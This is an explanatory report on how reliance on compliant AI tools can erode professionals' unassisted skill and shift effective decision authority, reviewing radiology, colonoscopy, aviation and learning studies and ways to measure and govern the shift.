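# How human expertise and decision authority shift under rule-compliant AI, and how to measure and govern the shift

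## What does it mean for expertise and authority to shift under compliant AI?

When people hand part of their work to an AI system, their ability to do that work alone may decline or never develop. They may also have less influence over the decisions they sign. Both can happen even when nobody breaks a rule and the AI is compliant, meaning that it works as specified and meets the safety and legal requirements that apply to it. Engineers described the problem in process plants and cockpits more than forty years ago, and economists later described something similar between managers and their subordinates. Researchers in medicine, law and computer science now study it in connection with AI.

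In a hypothetical hospital, the radiology department buys a regulator-approved tool that marks suspected nodules, small round growths that may be early cancers, on chest scans. A radiologist reviews each marked scan, then writes and signs the report. Before the purchase, the radiologists found 85 of every 100 nodules in a set of test scans, and with the tool they find 93. The department passes every annual audit of the tool's accuracy, the training records and the signatures. After two years, the radiologists repeat the test on comparable scans without the tool and find 78 of every 100 nodules. According to the logs, the staff rejected or changed about one in ten of the tool's recommendations in the first month, and now do so for about one in a hundred.

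The 93 is the department's assisted performance, how well the staff and the AI do the task together. The 85 and the 78 are unassisted performance, how well the staff do it with the AI switched off. The figure from the logs is the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that the staff reject or change. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a good radiologist will nearly always agree with a tool that is nearly always right. The catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the staff correct, would be more informative, but this department has never calculated it.

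### Skill loss and authority shift can come apart

The drop from 85 to 78 could be deskilling, a fall in the unassisted performance of someone who already had the skill. It could also be never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that people learn it from. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition" in their review of the medical literature, *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*. They connect it to medical training, in which novices gradually take on harder cases under supervision and miss that practice if a system keeps supplying the answer.

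A department's average detection rate doesn't show whether its radiologists have lost skill or less skilled ones have joined. Suppose a department has ten radiologists, three of whom arrived after the AI tool did. If the seven veterans still find 85 nodules in 100 and the newcomers find about 62, the average is 78. No individual has lost skill, so refresher courses for the veterans would waste money.

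Writers on medical training often add mis-skilling, or learning a distorted version of the skill from the AI's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that this can happen at any stage of a career. For example, a radiologist might learn from the tool to wrongly dismiss a certain kind of faint shadow.

An authority shift differs from an expertise shift and can happen in a week. If the hospital doubled each radiologist's daily list and required a written justification whenever a report departed from the tool's marks, the radiologists would still find 85 in 100 nodules with the tool off and enough time, but on a working day they would sign what the tool proposed.

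Radiologists can also lose a skill while keeping the authority to decide. If the software also measures the nodules, they may get worse at measuring by hand but still decide which patients need a biopsy, sometimes against the software's suggestion. Never-skilling can occur on its own too, for example if trainees cannot find nodules unaided but senior colleagues, who have kept their skills, reread every trainee's scan from scratch before signing.

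### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, shown by a signature, a role or a legal duty. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, including the ability to reach and enforce a different decision. An authority shift is a change in effective authority while formal authority does not change.

The distinction between formal and effective authority comes from organisational economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls effective authority "real" authority. Its everyday examples are about people: shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them.

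They explained this with a small model. A boss has to choose among several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. She learns what they are worth with probability E, and a higher E costs her more effort. Her subordinate studies them as well, learns their worth with probability e, and recommends the one he likes best. If the boss has informed herself, she picks her own favourite. If she has not and he has, she accepts his recommendation, because a project chosen blind could be far worse. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

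E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite. The subordinate has effective authority with probability (1 − E) × e. The boss never gives up her right to overrule him.

In radiology, the radiologist is in the boss's position and the tool is in the subordinate's. Suppose the tool produces a usable recommendation on 95% of scans, and the radiologist forms her own view on 60%. The tool's output then decides 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of the scans. If longer worklists cut her independent readings to 10%, that share rises to about 86%, even though she still signs every report.

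The analogy is imperfect because the subordinate in the model has private interests and works harder if he expects to get his way. A detection tool has no such interests, so the part of the theory about initiative doesn't apply. The part about information carries over well, with α measuring how well the tool's recommendations serve the patient. It also explains rubber-stamping without assuming laziness, since this is the best choice available to a boss who knows too little. Aghion and Tirole list ordinary working conditions that put her in that position, including overload and urgent decisions. Deskilling has a similar effect, because a radiologist who has lost some of her skill needs more time to form her own view and so will form one less often.

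Authority can also shift through the selection of what people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists' distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about control over which hypotheses and evidence reach the decision-maker. In the radiology department, a radiologist may never consider a nodule that the AI did not mark. The override rate will not capture this, because there was no recommendation to reject.

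### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation and human skill conflict. It covers process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few moves and the plant's output shifts smoothly to the new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching screens, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Operators' knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on the results, which classroom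 teaching does not replace.

The timing makes matters worse, because operators take over when something is wrong with the plant and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once can't do.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The more basic problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator,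 then asked the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator cannot follow the machine's decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The paper makes two other points that matter a great deal for AI. Operators who had once run the plant by hand relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have, which is never-skilling described in different terms. The most reliable systems may also need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have a reason to practise.

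Bainbridge's argument probably applies only in part to the radiologists. They still look at every scan, so they get some practice, and a nodule detector is not an autopilot. But they spend less time searching unmarked images. Bainbridge also relied on the human-factors research of the time and ran no experiment on skill loss. Modern measurements conflict with each other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which unassisted detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations after routine AI use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss among 13 endoscopists.

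Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It differs from fading skill, though people often confuse the two. An excellent radiologist can spot a nodule on her first morning with the tool, then dismiss it because the software didn't mark it.

### Approving each decision and monitoring the system

The usual answer to these worries is to keep a human involved, which can mean two different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the human does nothing.

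When a radiologist has to sign each report before it is released, engineers call her a "human in the loop". Suppose the hospital later lets the tool clear scans with no suspected nodules automatically, while one radiologist watches the stream and can pull any scan back. She is now a "human on the loop", and decisions go through unless she intervenes. An established scale of automation levels puts these arrangements a single step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step is a change in kind. If the radiologist is distracted, reports that would have waited for her signature under the first arrangement go out unchecked under the second.

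That sometimes makes the gate safer, but a person who clicks "approve" on everything contributes no judgement, even though the process requires them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this happens with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

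An overseer is the person assigned to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it. Baum and Laux require the overseer to be properly prepared, and to be able to monitor the system consciously and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. On their account, approving does not by itself make someone an overseer, which seems harsh on a radiologist who reads every scan carefully before signing. They accept that one person can be both approver and overseer, but they worry that someone who helps to run a process has less critical distance from it.

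They also offer a test that bears directly on effective authority, which is whether the human could, at least in principle, have reached the same judgement independently. After a radiologist has used the tool for enough years, her idea of what a suspicious nodule looks like may come partly from the tool's marks. She can still overrule it, but she will be using standards it helped to form, and she may share some of its blind spots.

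### Why the audits find nothing

The hypothetical hospital's auditors did their job. They checked the tool, its paperwork and whether signatures were present, and found all of these in order, but the change was in the staff.

A tool's accuracy is weak evidence about the people who use it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Testing only the model would have greatly overestimated how well doctors performed with it. Auditing assisted performance is better, but it can also mislead, because the radiology department's 93 may hold steady while the tool is running even if the radiologists' own skill declines.

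The other difficulty is timing. Approval usually happens at one point, and later checks tend to repeat it, but skill and influence drift over months or years. Natali and colleagues call deskilling gradual and often imperceptible. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, describes existing governance methods as "largely static", although organisations repeatedly decide how much weight to give an AI's recommendations. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that European rules on human oversight largely assume a stable relation between human competence and machine capability.

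To see the change, the hospital would have to test its staff repeatedly. It could schedule AI-off practice, which is regular work without the AI to keep or test a skill. It could also measure a catch rate using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the work stream to test whether the overseer notices them.

### A shift is not by itself a harm

On an ordinary day the department now finds 93 nodules in 100, up from 85, and its patients are better off. Real tools can bring similar gains. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* also observes that humans have already lost many cognitive skills over the years. Some of what looks like loss may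 be a change in the job. In one of the possible paths described in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, doctors' core competence moves from memorising to checking and adapting what the AI produces.

Whether the shift does harm depends on what others rely on the radiologists to do. If the tool goes down for a week, the radiologists work at their unassisted level of 78, which is worse than patients would have had before the hospital bought the tool. If the hospital treats the signature as an independent check on the tool, it relies on a check that has weakened unnoticed, and the radiologist who signs may have to answer for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. A hospital with a tested backup system and an honest record of which decisions the software determines could reasonably accept the same fall in unassisted skill.

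## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas and other growths before they turn into cancer. Clinics already track each endoscopist's performance with a standard score, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Clinics can switch the software off, so researchers can compare how the same doctors perform unassisted before and after they get used to it.

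### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied records from four Polish centres that installed AI detection software in November and December 2021 for a larger randomised trial. After installation, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

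Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the software off, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, which is roughly the range of true drops that fit the data if chance is the only source of error.

The researchers also calculated an odds ratio, which let them adjust for the patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of examinations with one divided by the number without. They were 226 to 569 (0.40) before and 145 to 503 (0.29) after, a ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. After adjustment, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

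Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved, but the size of the drop varied. The detection rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be due to chance, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. The centres with the highest starting rates also lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, whatever happens in between.

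### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same winter, so anything else that changed between autumn 2021 and early 2022 could have caused some or all of the drop. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take people off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing a different kind of patient, and they may have been in more of a hurry. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check whether the doctors hurried because they had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out.

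The later patients included more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate, and were slightly younger (a median age of 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result. But the records gave no reason for the referral in 37% of cases, so the analysis could not fully adjust for differences in why patients were referred.

The results from the AI days seem to me the most awkward part of the study for a simple story of lost skill.

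In the same three months, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software, compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take the fall from 28.4% to 25.3% as a sign that the doctors' skills had declined. They add that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. The rate could also have fallen because the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas, or because busier doctors found fewer with or without the software. The fall could also be chance, since the odds ratio was 0.80 with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02, which includes 1.

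The lack of a significant fall in the study's secondary outcomes is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes this objection in its summary of the published criticism and describes the result as hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of a fifth is about the same proportion as in the main result, and its confidence interval only just includes zero. Advanced adenomas, the ones most closely linked to later cancer, held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

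### Lost skill or less attention?

Three months is a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary drift did not cause the drop, since experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much over such a short period. The same reasoning counts against the idea that AI eroded those skills.

Their proposed explanation is that people who get used to decision support may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment tested what happens after months of use, but both are consistent with the idea that the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less thoroughly. Whether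 the doctors lost attention or skill matters for the remedy, because attention could recover in days, while a lost skill might need retraining.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may instead have reallocated their skills. With a tool that reliably marks growths, an endoscopist might spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The Polish records don't measure either, so this remains a guess. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials. Puig and Pellisé, who co-authored the Polish study, also urge caution in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026). The journal printed an erratum to the study in November 2025, though Sánchez still gives the same two detection rates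 in a review from October 2026.

### The Norwegian trial

In a study planned in advance, Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025 as they worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, and the total came to 5,013. They had expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last after its removal.

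Six of the 13 doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the researchers detected no deskilling. The detection rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either.

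The 0.93 is not adjusted for changes in the mix of patients. The share of the experienced group's patients who had come for a follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change would have lowered the detection rate slightly even if the doctors' skill had stayed the same.

The trial has two weaknesses as evidence that AI does no harm. Like the Polish study, it had no group that went without AI throughout, so improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and seldom used it. If so, those doctors had little opportunity to become dependent on it, and we could learn little from their results about people who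 rely on AI heavily.

### Can both results be right?

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| AI at the time of the later measurement | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
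| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included |
| Detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted |

The similar starting rates are a coincidence, because the two teams counted different things. A 3 mm adenoma counted only in Poland, while a 6 mm growth that was not an adenoma counted only in Norway, where doctors estimated size by eye and did not wait for a laboratory result. If endoscopists who lean on AI first start to miss the smallest growths, the decline would show up only in the Polish measure.

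Pedersen and colleagues consider the timing more important. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop in performance that appears during regular use and fades after doctors stop using AI would explain both results.

Chance could also explain much of the gap. The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. At the Polish starting rate, an odds ratio in that range would mean a loss of roughly two to five percentage points, which is compatible with both studies. Overlap is not a proper test of whether two results differ, but the ratio of the two odds ratios gives a rough one. That ratio is 0.74 (0.69 divided by 0.93), with a confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.03. Because the interval includes 1, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the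 two teams had measured exactly the same thing.

A fall in unassisted detection during regular AI use is plausible and worth a proper trial. The Polish study does not establish that AI caused the fall, and its six-point figure can't be generalized to other hospitals, let alone other professions. The Norwegian trial makes a large and lasting loss unlikely among the six experienced doctors who took part, but its interval still allows for a drop of about five points.

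### Three years of AI in half the rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms and spread patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

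Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who started lower showed no significant change. As in the Polish study, AI stayed in use alongside unassisted work, so regular switching between the two does not always lead to a measurable drop in detection.

The study is less reassuring than its size suggests. Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years could hide an effect of AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that the study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial is wrong, however, that the drop in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, because every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

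*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that doctors in the Japanese data found significantly more adenomas above 5 mm without AI than with it. They also found invasive cancer at more than double the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Alternatively, the patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed, since they weren't randomly assigned. If the group without AI had more disease to find, its detection rates would overstate the doctors' unassisted skill.

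### Evidence from other professions

Outside colonoscopy, the studies tend to measure something close to skill loss rather than skill loss itself. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical novices, describes two that involve practising professionals. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that professional Go players made better unaided decisions in tournaments after studying the moves of an AI stronger than any human. Sundaresan and Guler (2025) found that organisations improved less with experience if they had adopted clinical recommendation systems.

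The two results are compatible. Go players use AI to prepare but must play without it, so they get constant unaided practice and quick feedback. A clinician with a recommendation system can usually use it when making the real decision. A flatter learning curve is also different from deskilling, because an organisation can improve more slowly without any of its staff getting worse.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is the registration for a randomised trial of up to 350 patent lawyers. About two thirds would receive a specialised drafting tool and training, and the rest would work as before. Both groups would draft and critique patents in two rounds three months apart, and expert raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI. This design has the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lacked. However, it can detect deskilling only if the AI group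 also has to work without the tool, and the registration is ambiguous about that. If the lawyers keep the tool in both rounds, the trial measures assisted performance. He and colleagues cite the resulting 2026 paper when they warn that effects on experts may differ from effects on novices.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. The concern about them rests on studies of other kinds of imaging and on general theory about automation.

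### Pilots and the effects of disuse

Aviation has a much longer history of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying the level of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

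In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), in which 126 airline pilots flew a manual landing approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Both aviation studies tested pilots at one point in time, so they can show which skills are weak and which pilots are weaker, but not how much skill any pilot has lost.

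*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles that tracked how well people retained a skill after they stopped using it. The loss was slight within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, it reached 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below about 92% of the original group's scores. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, in line with what Casner and colleagues saw in the simulator.

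This research supports worry about people who hand a task over completely, such as a programmer who stops reading code. It doesn't fit the Polish endoscopists well, because they kept practicing. After the software arrived, they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and in the rest they still guided the camera and watched the screen. With that much practice, they should not have lost a fifth of their detection rate to disuse in three months, which is another reason to suspect reduced attention or a change in the patients.

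### What professionals report and fear

Much of the writing on AI and deskilling concerns expectations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if the software just supplied a diagnosis, and they worried most about juniors who had never worked without it. Others thought the software could help teach interpretation by highlighting the relevant part of the trace. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of how specialists in lung procedures perceive the risk. In June 2026, Scientific American quoted an expert who worried that future programmers might not understand the foundations of coding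 well.

These accounts are useful for deciding where to look for skill loss, but they can't establish how much has occurred, because people may not notice a gradual decline in themselves or may fear one that isn't happening. The clinicians in the electrocardiogram study were also mostly predicting what would happen to other people.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. Its researchers studied a radiation oncology department that used AI to plan cancer treatment, where staff told them they felt their instincts were at risk. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, who work out how to deliver the radiation dose, to create a plan from scratch without AI. The paper presents the result as demonstrable deskilling, but the exercise was informal, involved only a couple of people and had no comparable score from before the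 AI arrived. It therefore can't distinguish a loss of skill from a hard case, an unfamiliar setting or a bad day.

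## Do people still become skilled when AI helps them from the start?

The endoscopists in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to find growths before they had software to mark them. A trainee who starts today may have the software from the first day, so the worry is that they will never develop the skill themselves, which is called never-skilling. Researchers can test for this more directly than for deskilling by teaching people something new, giving AI to a randomly chosen group, and then testing everyone without it. Most of these experiments have used students or online volunteers and lasted a single session, and their results conflict.

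### Performance during practice and durable learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does while practising, from learning, the change that remains after a delay and carries over to new problems. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) applies this distinction to AI and notes that either can occur without the other. A pupil can get every exercise right but remember little a month later, while a classmate can progress slowly and make many mistakes but remember a great deal.

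Effort is one reason for this. Suppose one student rereads a chapter until it feels familiar, while another closes the book and tries to write down what was in it. The second method is slower and less pleasant, but the student who uses it will usually remember more a week later. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". Recalling things, checking one's own work and correcting mistakes all slow practice down, but they help build skill. If an AI does those steps, practice becomes easier, but people may learn less from it.

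Some difficulties don't help people learn, and learners can also be left with too much to work out alone. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told by the AI what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who were only prompted to reflect on it. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the prompts.

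### Experiments in which AI users learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared ordinary practice with two tools built on GPT-4, among nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkish high-school maths classes. One tool was an open chatbot that would supply answers. The other was a tutor that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions.

During practice, scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than in the control group, and 127% higher with the tutor. The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while the scores of those who had used the tutor did not differ detectably from the control group's. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggested that pupils had used the open chatbot as a "crutch". Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds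 Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school that judged the tools by practice work alone might have concluded that AI had dramatically improved learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers. None of them had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

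The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The often-quoted 17% is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

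The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of these errors were typos that taught them nothing about Trio. Others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers had to learn how it works to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI got better at debugging, though they did not test that separately.

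Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but not to programming, so the experiment is also relevant to experienced people learning something new.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

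| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version exaggerated the effect because its screening let more weak participants remain in the AI group. People had to solve at least three practice problems to be included, and those with AI could do this by copying answers. In the improved version, everyone took a short pretest without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The remaining difference in skipping could have been due to chance, so the evidence for reduced persistence is weaker than the evidence for lower scores. Pay also didn't depend on the answers, so people had little reason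 to keep trying.

These results don't show that AI made anyone worse at fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they had more real practice. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) warns against interpreting such a gap as lost skill.

Liu and colleagues tested people almost immediately, as did Shen and Tamkin, so both studies measured learning in only a limited sense. Two other experiments tested people later. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned programming with an AI code generator did about as well a day later as those who had learned without one, scoring 61% against 63% on writing code. After a week, they made more errors when writing code from scratch (an average of 1.58 against 0.99).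 Fan also reports a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 120 participants, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Experiments in which AI users learned as much or more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and supervisors watched both groups. Everyone then took a test without AI.

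Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the control group. On a surprise test a week later, again without AI, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.01 to 0.44, so the lasting gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays without AI in the second session, with similar uncertainty.

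Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to look things up during the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes left out those who admitted it, the effect fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody admitted to cheating in the second session and no supervisor caught anyone, so cheating is less likely to explain the later result, though that result is less certain. The average effect on students who used AI was probably larger than the one measured, because about 30% of those with access never used it.

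The positive result is also fairly typical of experiments on students. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that compared AI with no AI and tested people unassisted, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). They left out studies of working professionals and online volunteers, so the average excludes Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Liu and colleagues' participants. Many experiments test purpose-built tutors, so they provide little evidence about the open chatbots most people use. Published averages may also be too high, since Fan cites a review of AI in maths education that found signs of substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

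The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents at one firm as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky recounts that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during outages, when they had to work without it, and that less experienced agents had begun to communicate more like the firm's best performers.

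This is encouraging because these people were learning a real job rather than a laboratory task. But it is weaker evidence than a randomised test of unassisted skill, because it depends on the work that happened to arrive during an outage. Support work may also be unusually easy to learn from suggestions. An agent reads a good reply, decides whether to send it, sees how the customer reacts and soon handles a similar case. A pupil who copies the answer to an equation gets almost none of that feedback. Tsipursky offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has tested it by varying the feedback.

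Contractor and Reyes report that, in the trial of patent lawyers described earlier, the AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. In customer support, by contrast, the benefit went mostly to newcomers. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was good in a draft and adopt it.

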